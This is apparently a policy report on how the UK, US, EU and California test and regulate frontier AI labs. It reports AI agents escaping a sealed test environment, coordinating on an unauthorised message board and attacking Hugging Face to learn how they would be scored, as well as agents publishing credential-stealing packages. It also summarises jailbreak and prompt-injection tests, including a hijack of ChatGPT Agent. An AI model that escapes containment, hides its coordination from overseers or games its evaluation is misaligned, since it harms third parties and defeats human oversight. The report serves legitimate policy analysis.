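By September 2026 the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with AISI until the US government had tested them, which showed AISI that it could not rely on the labs' goodwill alone. *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026) relays Politico's report that the request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director, and adds that a British official confirmed it. An unnamed American official said that the labs were American companies and that the aim was to secure US systems before partners received the models.

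Anthropic seems to have complied. It did not give AISI its Mythos 5.1 model, which it had made available only to a group of US organisations. On 22 September it released Claude Opus 5.5, and OpenAI released GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) reports that the American request also covered these launches, and that this was the second time in a month that Anthropic had not submitted a model.

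The two governments had twice promised closer cooperation than this, but neither promise helped AISI in September. The US Department of Commerce's *U.S. and UK Announce Partnership on Science of AI Safety* said in 2024 that the two institutes would "work seamlessly with each other". The White House's *Memorandum of Understanding* with Britain on technology, signed a year before the dispute, also provided for a closer partnership between the institutes.

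On 11 October the Telegraph reported that the administration had dropped its request. The interruption had lasted 17 days, by Cavanaugh and Camilleri's count. *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026), a Reuters report carried by the Straits Times, describes the change as a softer stance on international safety work but gives no reason for it. Britain may have pressed for the reversal, or the American agencies may have finished their tests.

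If a lab finishes a model three weeks before launch, a 17-day delay leaves four days for British tests. That is probably enough time to run automated questions, but not for an expert to spend a week looking for a jailbreak. AISI could test the model after launch, but by then the public could use it too.

Cavanaugh and Camilleri want AISI to depend less on privileged access. They suggest that it set requirements for private testing companies and concentrate on research problems such as how to identify and trace AI agents. This would make AISI harder to sideline. However, a private tester without legal powers can't compel a lab to give it access either, and it also has customers to please.

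### The bill that has not arrived

The Labour Party promised in its 2024 election manifesto to put binding rules on the few companies that build the most powerful models. More than two years later the government has not introduced an AI bill. *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* (Breese, 2026) quotes the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, as refusing to "do a bill for the sake of doing a bill". Narayan argued that nobody could build superintelligence in Britain anyway, because the country lacks the energy and data centres, and because copyright law makes it illegal to train a frontier language model there.

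John Buyers, a technology lawyer, said that this overstated English law. A developer who trains a model on unlicensed material risks a lawsuit from the owners, but the training itself is not banned. The argument also doesn't address AISI's problem. Most of the models it tests come from American companies, and British people and businesses can use them regardless of where they were trained.

Ministers may be seeking the power by another route. *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* (Smith, 2026) reports that in October the government added a clause to its Cyber Security and Resilience Bill that would let it inspect AI companies anywhere in the world and test their platforms. Smith objects that this discretion is too broad. The Prime Minister's Office said on 30 November that the government would pass the bill, but its summary covers essential services, data centres and the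 reporting of attacks and does not mention the clause.

Members of Parliament want more than testing by consent. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) lists ten gaps in British AI law, including the lack of statutory powers for model access and the lack of a power to stop dangerous activity. Twelve days after it appeared, Prime Minister Andy Burnham told a committee of MPs that independent experts should be able to check how developers manage risks. He added that these experts could be "potentially embedded within the AI labs", according to the transcript in Byrne's *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham* (2026). But in its announcement that day, the government asked companies to be transparent and offered them AISI's help, so for now the experts would still need the companies' consent.

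If the clause becomes law, Britain will have more leverage over Google DeepMind, which is based in London, than over any other lab. OpenAI and Anthropic also have staff and customers in Britain. A British court could fine their British businesses, but it would struggle to obtain an unreleased model from a server in California if the US government objected.

### America's institute

The Biden administration set up the US AI Safety Institute inside NIST, and in August 2024 the institute signed testing agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI that provided for access to their major new models before and after release. In June 2025 the Trump administration renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, also made CAISI the industry's main point of contact in the federal government for testing and research on commercial AI. It now has to help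 the labs while assessing their products sceptically.

On 5 May 2026 CAISI announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. MeriTalk's *CAISI enters security testing agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI* reports that it had also renegotiated its two older agreements to fit the administration's priorities. The five agreements cover tests before release, later assessments and other research. They also allow testing in classified environments, where officials can discuss questions about weapons that they can't discuss on an ordinary network.

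By then CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, or about two a month since the first agreements. Some were of models that were still unreleased. NIST's announcement doesn't list the models or separate tests done before release from later ones, so outsiders can't work out how many launches CAISI missed.

CAISI's budget is small for this amount of work. Axios' *Inside the alternative playbook to AI regulation* puts it at $15 million, which is 18% of the $84 million a year that the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, estimates CAISI needs to carry out its tasks under the president's AI plan. If AISI's £240 million covers three years, the British institute has about seven times as much money as CAISI each year.

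CAISI has also lost influence within its own government. Kevin Frazier, a law scholar quoted by Axios, calls it underfunded and "sidelined". Under the June 2026 order, the director of the National Security Agency decides which models are advanced enough for early government review. The computer scientist John Thickstun asks in Insurance Journal's *Trump Takes Hands-Off Approach to AI Cybersecurity in New Order* (2026) what the government would do with a model it received 30 days early. A software maker can patch a flaw that a security researcher reports, but there is no equivalent patch for a model's general skill at hacking. An agency without the power to delay a launch can do little except warn people and repair its own systems.

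### What the tests found

The two institutes published their first joint test of an unreleased model in November 2024. They had tested an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet for skill in biology, hacking and software development, and compared it with its predecessor and with OpenAI's models. In the hacking tests, the model had to break into practice systems and find hidden pieces of text. It solved 36% of the problems that AISI rated apprentice-level, against 29% for the best earlier model. The American testers also used publicly known jailbreaks to get past the built-in safeguards, and succeeded in most cases.

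Anthropic released the model on 22 October, four weeks before the report came out, so customers who wanted to know the results before using it had to wait. The institutes gave Anthropic their findings before the launch, but the report doesn't show that the company changed anything in response.

A later American test had a clearer effect. In July 2025 CAISI got early access to ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that operates a computer on the user's behalf, and later attacked the released version. Its testers found two security flaws, which OpenAI's engineers at first thought were harmless because of other defences. CAISI then combined the flaws with hidden instructions that the agent would read and obey. In about half of its attempts, this let an attacker take over the agent's computer session and impersonate the user on websites where the user had logged in. OpenAI said it fixed the problem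 within one business day.

The institutes can be blunter about models whose weights anyone can download, because they don't need permission to test them. CAISI tested three models from the Chinese company DeepSeek on 19 sets of problems and published the results in the autumn of 2025. The most secure of the three complied with 94% of plainly malicious requests when testers used a common jailbreak, compared with 8% for the American models in the study. Agents built on it were also 12 times as likely as agents built on the American models to follow malicious instructions planted by an attacker. DeepSeek continued to release open models after CAISI published these results.

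AISI later tested one of these, DeepSeek V4-Pro, together with another Chinese model, GLM-5.2. It compared their hacking abilities with those of closed models, whose developers keep the weights private. The two open models performed about as well as the best closed models released four to seven months earlier. The gap had been six to ten months through most of 2025. Its length matters to governments estimating how long a restriction on a closed model will keep its abilities out of general circulation.

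Institutes can test open models without the developer's consent, but only after release, when anyone can download the model and the developer can't recall it.

### How to judge an institute's independence

Taxpayers fund both institutes and neither charges labs for tests, which is better than having companies pay their examiners. The remaining pressure comes from governments, which want investment, useful software and victory over foreign competitors. CAISI's report on DeepSeek suited the American government, and Lutnick presented it as proof of American superiority. The results may be accurate, but they don't show that CAISI could publish equally damaging figures about an American partner.

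AISI's freedom to speak was partly tested in November 2026. In a letter to Burnham, the AI Security Institute (2026) warned that AI could advance faster than people's ability to oversee and control it, but stressed how uncertain this was. The letter's publication was encouraging because the warning concerned companies with which Britain has partnerships. However, Burnham had asked AISI to publish it and quoted it to support a policy he was announcing that day, so this was an easier test than a finding that embarrassed a minister would be.

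Outsiders also need to know what an institute has left out. Suppose it tests 100 models and finds serious problems in 20, and the labs let it publish half of the 80 clean results and none of the bad ones. Even if all 40 published reports were accurate, together they would mislead readers by showing no serious problems when the institute had found them in one of every five models.

Cavanaugh and Camilleri confirm that AISI has no legal power to demand access to models, and CAISI's agreements are also voluntary. A lab can share a model after its release, as Google did with Gemini 2.5 Pro. The European Commission, by contrast, can demand access to a model under the EU's AI Act.

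The institutes' findings have changed what a lab did in at least one case, the ChatGPT Agent repair, and the dozens of vulnerabilities AISI found presumably led to other repairs. The labs wanted to sell these products, and they gained from a free security check. None of these cases shows an institute delaying a launch against a lab's wishes. When the US government restricted Anthropic's models in June 2026, the warning about a jailbreak had come from Amazon, according to Axios.

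### Does consent buy silence?

Critics of this system think that an institute holds back public criticism to keep its access to models. Its staff know that they may lose access to the next model if they publish a harsh report, even if the lab never threatens them. The lab can also give them less time, a weaker version or a slower reply. Labs also control what private evaluators publish. The MP Liam Byrne told Burnham that Anthropic had recently redacted much of the evidence in an outside evaluator's report. METR also needed OpenAI's cooperation to investigate how the company's agents had broken into the website Hugging Face.

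Defenders reply that the institutes get cooperation that would be hard to require by law. A legal order could make a lab hand over a model, but the testers also need engineers who will explain how the safeguards work and admit where they are worried. A company that expects a fine will send its lawyers to that conversation. OpenAI discussed its defences with CAISI and then learned that it had been wrong about them. It might have been less open with a prosecutor. The labs' willingness to supply models without safeguards also supports this view, although a statute could require that too.

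Aviation suggests that governments can combine voluntary disclosure with the power to compel evidence. Since 1976 American pilots have been able to report their own mistakes confidentially to a programme run by NASA, and the regulator usually waives penalties for unintentional violations that they report. Pilots are candid partly because of this protection, but it doesn't stop investigators of serious accidents from demanding records and testimony.

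A similar division for AI would let labs discuss most weaknesses in private while giving the institute a legal right to see any frontier model before release. The details would be difficult to work out, especially for a country like Britain, where the main labs it would oversee are abroad. A register would be much easier to set up. The institute could publish, for every model, the date it received access, how long it had, whether the safeguards were on, and whether the lab refused any of its requests. This would reveal no dangerous instructions and few commercial secrets, and labs could agree to it in their next memorandum.

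## The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 lets officials demand access to a model and fine a company that refuses, powers that the British and American institutes lack. The Act puts duties on the developers of general-purpose AI models, and the AI Office, part of the European Commission, enforces them. The Act describes these duties in broad terms, so the Commission had the details worked out in a code of practice, through talks with the companies and hundreds of other participants. Companies can choose whether to sign the code.

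### What the AI Act requires

A general-purpose model can do many different tasks. Under the Commission's guidelines, a model counts as general-purpose if it can generate language and its training took more than 10²³ FLOP (single arithmetic operations), according to PubAffairs Bruxelles' *EU rules on general-purpose AI models start to apply tomorrow*. The provider of such a model must document it, have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data.

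The Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP poses "systemic risk". Its provider must also notify the Commission, evaluate the model, reduce the risk of large-scale harm, protect the model against theft and report serious incidents.

The duties began on 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. Companies whose models were already on the market when the duties began have until August 2027 to comply. Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026) lists the Commission's powers. The Commission can request documents, obtain access to a model for evaluation, require a company to reduce a risk, restrict a model's sale or have it withdrawn from the European market, and impose fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For a lab with a turnover of €20 billion, the maximum fine is €600 million.

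Later amendments did not change these powers. The Commission proposed an "AI omnibus" in November 2025 to simplify the Act, and negotiators reached a political agreement on it in May 2026. It delays the rules for high-risk uses of AI, such as hiring, until December 2027. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* points out that the delay does not directly affect the AI Office's powers over general-purpose models.

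### How the code was written

Drafting began in September 2024 with an online meeting of almost a thousand participants from companies, universities, civil society and governments. They joined four working groups, one on transparency and copyright and one each on assessing systemic risks, reducing them by technical means, and governing them inside a company. The Commission appointed independent experts to chair the groups and write the text, including the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and the former member of the European Parliament Marietje Schaake. They published drafts in November, December and March, missed a deadline of 2 May 2025, and finished on 10 July, about three weeks before the duties began.

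The companies had better access to the drafters than anyone else. In *Coded for Privileged Access* (2025), the campaign groups Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl reported that the chairs held separate workshops with model providers, including Google, Microsoft, Meta, Amazon and OpenAI. Most other participants could submit written comments, but in the large meetings they relied on an online tool to vote for one another's questions.

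The Commission had announced this arrangement at the start. It explained that providers were the code's main addressees and promised to share minutes of the workshops with everyone else. The Act itself gives companies the larger role, since it lets the AI Office invite providers to help draw up codes, while civil society and others "may support the process". Drafters need to know what a lab can measure, and only the labs could tell them. But the labs also had the most to gain from a weaker text, and their critics were not at the workshops to answer them.

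### What changed between drafts

The biggest dispute was over which risks companies would have to assess. The first draft listed six: cyberattacks, chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, loss of control, automated AI research, manipulation, and large-scale discrimination. By the third draft, only four were compulsory. Discrimination had moved to a second list of risks that companies only had to consider, and automated AI research was no longer a separate category. Several of the politicians who had negotiated the Act protested to the Commission that a code could not narrow a law that Parliament had passed.

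The drafters had a legal argument for the change. The Act defines systemic risk as risk specific to the capabilities of the most advanced models, and even a much weaker model can discriminate. But the same definition mentions harm to fundamental rights. The final code kept the four compulsory risks. It also told companies to look for other risks, including risks to fundamental rights, and to decide for themselves which were systemic.

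The copyright chapter also became weaker. The third draft asked companies to make reasonable efforts to find out whether datasets they got from others respected copyright. The final version left this out.

These changes went in the direction the industry wanted, but its lobbying may not have caused them. The American government had also objected to the code, and the Commission was trying to simplify its digital rules generally. The companies also didn't get everything they wanted. In July 2025, more than 40 European businesses, including Mistral, asked for a two-year pause in the Act, and the Commission refused.

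The safety chapter also remained much stricter than the voluntary pledges made in Washington and Seoul. A signatory must send the AI Office its safety framework and a report on each of its most advanced models, usually by the day of launch. It must also bring in independent evaluators, unless the model is similar to one already shown to be safe or no qualified evaluator can be found.

### Who signed

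Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI signed the code. No large Chinese developer was among the first signatories in August 2025. Google signed despite saying that the Act and the code risked slowing the development of AI in Europe.

Meta refused to sign the code. Joel Kaplan, its head of global affairs, wrote in July 2025 that Europe was "heading down the wrong path on AI". He objected that the code created legal uncertainty for developers and that some of its measures went far beyond the Act. Signing was optional, so a company that thought a measure went too far could comply with the Act in its own way, as Meta chose to do. Meta still had reason to resist such measures, because they can become compulsory in practice if the AI Office treats the code as its standard for everyone.

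Elon Musk's xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. It said other parts of the code were "profoundly detrimental to innovation" and called the copyright rules overreach. The safety chapter calls for independent evaluators, but a few weeks later xAI dropped outside testing from its own safety policy.

### What a signature buys

A signatory can use the code to show that it complies with the Act. A company that does not sign has the same duties but must prove that its own methods are adequate, and the Commission has warned that such companies may receive more requests for information. The Commission promised signatories "increased trust" and said it would concentrate on whether they were following the code. It can take a company's commitments under the code into account when setting a fine.

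A company that refuses to sign the code is still subject to the AI Office's powers. The office can demand documents from Meta, which didn't sign, and can test its models and fine it, just as it can with Google, which signed.

During the drafting, the Commission could also threaten to write common rules itself and make them binding if no adequate code was finished by August 2025. In the economists' terms, this was an unusually strong background threat, because it did not need a legislature to pass a new law. The delay to July probably weakened the threat, since the Commission could not have written detailed rules of its own in the three weeks left before the duties began.

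### Asking to see Mythos

In the spring of 2026, before it had the power to compel labs to cooperate, the Commission sought access to two American models with advanced hacking capabilities. OpenAI offered access to its new model without being asked. Anthropic's Claude Mythos model was causing particular concern, but the Commission's spokesman, Thomas Regnier, could report only "good exchanges" with the company, according to KFGO, an American broadcaster.

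IAPP's *OpenAI grants European Commission access to new model* reports that Anthropic declined to meet members of the European Parliament and the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, reportedly because the invitation came at short notice. Regnier then said that once the AI Office's powers began in August, the Commission would ensure it got access to Mythos if needed. The Commission was not entirely ready either, as it had not yet decided which EU bodies would receive OpenAI's model, according to The Decoder's *The EU wants to regulate AI but needs OpenAI and Anthropic*.

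Anthropic later offered ENISA access to Mythos, according to Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*. The approaching date may have helped, since the company knew a refusal in May could lead to a formal demand in August. It had other reasons to cooperate, such as helping European organisations find the flaws that Mythos could exploit. OpenAI's offer was part of a wider campaign to win business from governments, so it is weak evidence of the law's effect.

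The Act gives the Commission a weaker right to inspect models that a lab keeps out of Europe. Stan (2026) writes in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* that the Commission can evaluate models before release. Some lawyers agree that a model intended for Europe must comply from the start of its development. But the Act mainly covers models on the European market, so a lab that releases a model only to selected American organisations can dispute the AI Office's right to see it. European officials would therefore have less legal power during that limited release, which is when they would most want to prepare their defences.

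### Enforcement since August 2026

The Commission wanted August to look like a continuation of its existing approach. It had spent a year holding "technical compliance dialogues" with providers, which it describes in *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* as its first tool of choice, with the new powers for cases where dialogue is not enough. This resembles the enforcement pyramid, in which a regulator starts with persuasion. Mätzler, whose firm represents AI providers, describes supervision up to that point as very cooperative in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*.

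| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 2 August | The AI Office's enforcement powers begin |
| 24 August | It sends its first formal requests for information |
| 11 September | The Commission's spokesman says it could recall models in extreme cases |
| October | OpenAI and Anthropic receive requests about their agents' attacks on other organisations |
| 4 December | Bloomberg reports that formal proceedings against both companies may open within weeks |

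*AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (Borak, 2026) reports that the first requests went to more than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia. Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology commissioner, told Euractiv that the safety questions covered protection against theft, access for outside evaluators and how labs monitor the use of their models (*L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*). Some providers did not receive these questions because they were already in close dialogue with the Commission. The copyright questions went to companies that had not published a summary of their training data or had ignored informal requests.

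A company that ignores a first request gets a second, and can be fined if it ignores that too. This gives the AI Office a penalty that is stronger than persuasion but less severe than a recall.

The October requests concerned two incidents. In July, OpenAI's agents had escaped from a test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a website for sharing AI models, and Anthropic had disclosed that its models had hacked three companies during tests. Both labs gave the AI Office documents voluntarily. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026), citing Euronews, reports that the office judged these insufficient and sent formal requests. According to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026), the Commission asked how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU, and what the labs had changed since. It also asked about reports that new models were becoming harder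 to monitor.

The labs may have a good legal defence. The Act exempts research and testing before a model goes on the market, and both incidents began in tests. The exemption does not cover testing "in real world conditions", but legislators meant that phrase for deliberate trials, so an accidental escape fits it badly. But Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*, reports that people familiar with the Commission's thinking told Bloomberg the incidents could count as a failure to assess risks during internal research.

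By early December the Commission had opened no formal proceedings against either lab and announced no fines under these rules. It said it was still assessing their replies. *EU draft lets AI Office restart 5-year fining clock* (Rijo, 2026) reports that draft procedural rules would let the Commission restart the five-year limit for imposing a fine with any of six kinds of investigative step, up to a maximum of ten years.

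Staffing is a bigger problem for the AI Office than time. Soares (2026), in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*, reports that the office has 145 staff, including 38 who work on AI safety and 34 on regulation and compliance. Britain's AI Security Institute has more technical staff than those two teams combined. The Commission has asked for 38 more people in the 2027 budget. A report by the policy group Pour Demain, cited by Lawfare, recommends having at least 160 people supervising general-purpose models by 2030.

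### Reporting serious incidents

The Act requires providers of the most advanced models to tell the AI Office about serious incidents "without undue delay", because a regulator can't ask about an incident it doesn't know about. The Hugging Face break-in looks like a success for this rule, because OpenAI reported it. Euronext's *EU talks OpenAI Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks* quotes officials as saying that both OpenAI and Anthropic told the Commission about their incidents before the public knew.

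LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We’re Lucky*, from the Institute for Law and AI, argues that the success owed a good deal to luck. The Act counts an incident as serious if it leads, directly or indirectly, to one of four results:

- death or serious harm to someone's health
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- a breach of EU laws that protect fundamental rights
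- serious harm to property or the environment

Legislators wrote this definition for finished products that use AI. They added the rules on general-purpose models after ChatGPT appeared, but never adapted the definition to them. The attack on Hugging Face injured nobody, and the site is not critical infrastructure under EU law. The only part of the definition that might apply is harm to property, which in the Act seems to mean physical property. Read literally, the law may not have required OpenAI to report the attack, one of the most serious AI incidents so far.

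The Commission tried to fill this gap by treating serious cybersecurity breaches as serious incidents in its guidelines. The code does the same, and gives signatories five days to make a first report of such a breach. Neither text binds a court, and it is unclear whether they cover attacks by a model as well as attacks on one. LawAI thinks they do, because one of the Commission's examples is a model copying itself out of a secure environment.

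Another difficulty is that, on a narrow reading, the Act does not apply to the model mainly responsible for the incident, an internal OpenAI model that the company did not intend to release. But agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol also took part, and OpenAI released that model to the public on 9 July, while the incident was under way. LawAI argues that Sol's involvement brought the whole incident under the Act, including the internal model's part. If the internal model had acted alone, OpenAI would have had a stronger case for not disclosing the incident.

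Two other incidents show what can happen when the reporting duty is this uncertain. In May 2026, OpenAI agents flooded RubyGems, a public code library, with hundreds of packages, some of which tried to steal users' passwords and other credentials. OpenAI did not report this to the AI Office. In June, an Australian government health portal was breached, and OpenAI has not said whether it reported that incident. LawAI does not accuse the company of breaking the law. OpenAI may have concluded that neither incident met the definition, and the Australian breach may have had no connection with Europe.

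The size of the maximum fine matters less than the chance of being caught. Suppose a lab with a turnover of €20 billion thinks there is a 20% chance that the AI Office would discover a hidden incident, and then a 10% chance of the maximum fine. The expected fine is €12 million. Disclosing the incident publicly could easily cost the lab more than that in lost customers and lawsuits, so it may prefer to stay silent. If the law were clear, the chance of a fine after discovery might rise to 50%, and the expected fine would be €60 million.

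LawAI recommends that the AI Office revise its guidelines to state explicitly that attacks by models count as reportable incidents, and to include near misses that reveal a greater danger. It would also extend reporting to internal models whose actions affect the EU, though it is not sure that the present Act allows this. Another proposal is to promise lenient treatment to companies that report, as aviation regulators do with pilots. The code already says that a report is not an admission of wrongdoing. California's SB 53 has a similar gap, because most of its incident categories apply only after someone has been hurt.

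### How much the law helped

The statute helped the Commission get an agreement. Most of the leading American labs accepted deadlines, independent evaluators and reports to a regulator, none of which they had accepted in such detail at the Seoul summit. They agreed because the statute would impose the duties anyway and the code was the easiest way to meet them.

The Commission made less use of its advantage in settling the code's content. It let the companies into private workshops, finished too late to use its own fallback, and accepted a final text that leaves many judgements about risk to the labs. It could not fine anyone for another year, so it may have valued many signatures more than a stricter code.

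Using the powers also strains relations with the United States. When the Commission announced a fine of €890 million against Google under a different law, President Trump accused the EU of "robbing" American companies and threatened retaliation. European leaders also want reliable access to American models. A lab may therefore doubt that the Commission would impose the maximum fine, even though the Google case suggests it is willing to impose large ones.

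Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, a research group that called for early use of the powers, told Soares that the first three to six months would probably set the tone for years. Four months in, the AI Office has used its power to ask questions, and has issued formal demands when it found voluntary answers inadequate. It has not yet shown that it can make a lab change its behaviour.

Formal proceedings against OpenAI and Anthropic could end without a fine. The Act lets a company offer commitments to reduce a systemic risk, and the Commission can then make them legally binding. The Commission would still be negotiating with the labs, but it could punish them for failing to keep their commitments.

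## California's agreement with OpenAI and its later lawsuit

Rob Bonta, the attorney general of California, had legal power over OpenAI before he started negotiating with it. OpenAI wanted to change its corporate form, and both Bonta and Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, could go to court to oppose the change. In October 2025 they chose not to, in return for promises about how OpenAI would govern itself. Just over a year later, Bonta sued OpenAI because its agents had broken into Hugging Face.

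### Why OpenAI needed two attorneys general

OpenAI began in 2015 as a Delaware non-profit whose mission was to ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity. It later raised money through a for-profit subsidiary that the non-profit controlled. It wanted to turn this subsidiary into a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a public purpose written into its charter. Under the first version of the plan, the non-profit would have stopped overseeing the business.

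A charity's directors cannot simply hand its property to investors. In April 2025 the San Francisco Foundation and other organisations petitioned California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, to act against OpenAI, citing a 1967 California ruling that a charity must devote all its assets to charitable purposes. They argued that he had a duty, as well as the power, to enforce this rule. California's charity law covers charities incorporated elsewhere if they do business or hold assets in the state, so Bonta had authority over OpenAI even though it was incorporated in Delaware.

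Delaware's attorney general represents the people a non-profit is meant to benefit. For OpenAI, these are "all of humanity", according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025).

Both officials therefore had a good alternative to a deal. If talks failed, they could have challenged the plan in court under existing law, and OpenAI would have had to wait or go ahead with its ownership in doubt. Fortune (2025) described Delaware's clearance as "a critical regulatory hurdle". A delay would have hurt OpenAI much more than it hurt the officials.

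### The negotiation

Jennings opened her review in October 2024 and hired outside lawyers and the investment bank Moelis to examine the deal. The following May, OpenAI told Bonta in its *Response to Petition for Attorney General Action* (2025) that the charities' petition rested on "serious misconceptions" about its mission and plans. OpenAI nevertheless changed its plan and kept the new company under the non-profit's control, which Jennings's office attributed to pressure from the two attorneys general.

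They also used the review to write to OpenAI's board, on 5 September 2025, about how its products interacted with users, especially children, a subject that had little to do with corporate form. Insurance Journal's *California AG Encouraged by OpenAI’s Stance on Chatbot Harms* (2025) reports that Bonta wanted the company to verify users' ages.

### What OpenAI accepted

Bonta's office and OpenAI signed a memorandum of understanding on 27 October 2025, and Jennings announced similar conditions the next day. The table lists the main terms of the California memorandum.

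| Subject | What OpenAI accepted | What the attorney general would hear |
|---|---|---|
| Control | The non-profit appoints the company's directors and can remove them | 21 days' notice before the non-profit agrees to a change of control |
| Mission | The company has the same mission as the non-profit | 21 days' notice of a change |
| Safety decisions | Directors consider only the mission, not shareholders' returns | Nothing automatically |
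| Safety committee | It can require safeguards or halt a release | Advance notice of changes to its authority, but not of its decisions |
| Location | Both headquarters stay in California | 21 days' notice of a move |
| Young users | OpenAI continues to reduce risks to teenagers and others | Nothing automatically |
| Reporting | A public report at least once a year | Quarterly meetings with senior company staff |

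The safety committee is part of the non-profit and can stop a release even when the model passes OpenAI's own risk thresholds. Its first chair under the agreement, Zico Kolter, may attend all the company's board meetings but may not be one of its directors. As written, the arrangement is a stronger internal check than anything in the White House pledges or the Seoul commitments, because the people who can stop a release do not answer to shareholders.

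Other terms are looser than they appear. The non-profit's control lasts only while it holds a special class of shares, and its own board decides whether to give them up. All but two of the non-profit's directors, Kolter and one other, can also sit on the company's board, where they would be overseeing themselves. OpenAI's promise to stay in California is subject to the directors' duties under Delaware law. OpenAI also promised the attorneys general that it would "continue to undertake measures" on young users, but the promise includes no standard or date and doesn't mention verifying ages.

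OpenAI's duty to stay in California also has little to do with protecting a charity. The memorandum opens with several paragraphs on the jobs and tax revenue the company brings to the state. *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI's Recapitalization Plan* (California Department of Justice, 2025) lists the commitment to remain there among the concessions Bonta had won. Mixing safety and investment carries the same risk here as in Britain's memorandums.

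### Who can enforce the agreement

Unlike Britain's memorandums with labs, California's memorandum with OpenAI has the main features of a contract. The two sides can end it only by mutual consent, and they agree to settle disputes in San Francisco Superior Court. Shopifreaks' *California attorney general Rob Bonta investigates OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack* (2026), a summary of reporting by Politico, calls it binding. The memorandum sets no penalty for a breach, so a court would have to choose the remedy.

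Only OpenAI and California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, are parties to the agreement, so a charity that suspects a breach has to persuade Bonta to act. Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, can act on her own conditions in that state.

Bonta's decision not to object also depended on OpenAI giving him accurate information and omitting nothing material. If OpenAI had misled him, he could argue that his consent was no longer valid. But reversing a restructuring after investors have received their shares would be much harder than blocking it beforehand.

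A breach of the notice rules might be easy to prove, since OpenAI cannot secretly move its headquarters. The agreement gives Bonta no veto, but if OpenAI does give notice, he can hire experts at the non-profit's expense, and the 21 days don't begin until he has all the material facts. Three weeks is still a short time to prepare a case against a transaction of this size, given that the original review took Jennings more than a year.

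It would be much harder to tell whether directors had ignored shareholders' interests when making a safety decision. Nobody outside the company sees the board's discussions, and a director who let a launch go ahead for commercial reasons could easily find a safety argument for it.

Outsiders can sometimes find evidence in documents that other companies publish. A coalition called EyesOnOpenAI wrote to Bonta about shares that OpenAI's leaders held in Cerebras, which does business with OpenAI, and called the holdings "evidence of self-dealing". According to ArcaMax, the coalition learned of the ties from a filing Cerebras made to sell shares to the public.

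### Objections to the bargain, and the officials' defence

In the April 2025 open letter *Not For Private Gain*, former OpenAI employees, academics and others asked the attorneys general to block the first version of the restructuring plan. In the San Francisco Foundation's *Calling on California Attorney General to protect OpenAI charitable assets*, foundation head Fred Blackwell valued the charitable assets at stake at more than $300 billion.

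The consumer group Public Citizen objected to the revised plan. Its *Letter to AG Bonta and AG Jennings* asked the two attorneys general to reject an arrangement that would give the non-profit a $100 billion stake in the company. Public Citizen argued that OpenAI had plainly operated as a for-profit business since at least November 2023, when the non-profit's board dismissed Sam Altman and took him back within days. If the board couldn't control the company then, a memorandum confirming its right to do so may not change much.

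CalMatters' *OpenAI just cut a deal with California* (2025) reported that critics considered the deal full of holes. A lawyer for Elon Musk, who owned a competing lab and was suing OpenAI, accused the attorneys general of trying to "sanitize OpenAI's unlawful conduct through a hastily arranged deal", according to Bloomberg Law's *Musk Lawyer Vows Legal Fight to Unwind OpenAI Restructuring* (2025). The charge of haste is weak, because Delaware Attorney General Kathy Jennings had spent more than a year on her review.

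The officials defended the agreement by saying they had preserved the non-profit's control and put safety ahead of profit. Jennings called it "a long and intensive negotiation" and said she and Bonta still had a duty to hold OpenAI accountable. They could fairly claim credit for the biggest change, since OpenAI's first plan would have removed the non-profit from oversight altogether. A lawsuit might have won more for the charity, but a judge might also have let the original plan go ahead.

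As OpenAI prepared to sell shares to the public, the coalition asked Bonta to reconsider the agreement. It wanted him to examine whether the non-profit was keeping its commitments and whether its board was independent enough, according to a press release from the Economic Security Project.

### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing the hacking ability of experimental models in an environment that was supposed to be cut off from the internet. Agents running on these models got out and attacked Hugging Face for about two and a half days. OpenAI said it learned of this only when Hugging Face told it, days later.

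OpenAI announced the incident on 21 July and published a fuller report on 26 August. The company said that the models had bypassed the controls meant to isolate them and had also compromised parts of its own research systems, but that its customers' data was unaffected. At Hugging Face, the agents reached only five customer datasets, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026).

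METR investigated the agents' behaviour and reasoning with OpenAI's cooperation. Its *Brief independent investigation* of August 2026 found that about 1,200 agents had communicated through an unauthorised message board and that about 700 of them joined the attack. Hugging Face believed the agents were after the answers to the test, but to METR they seemed mainly to be trying to find out how OpenAI would score them. Either way, the agents attacked another company in the course of trying to do well in a test.

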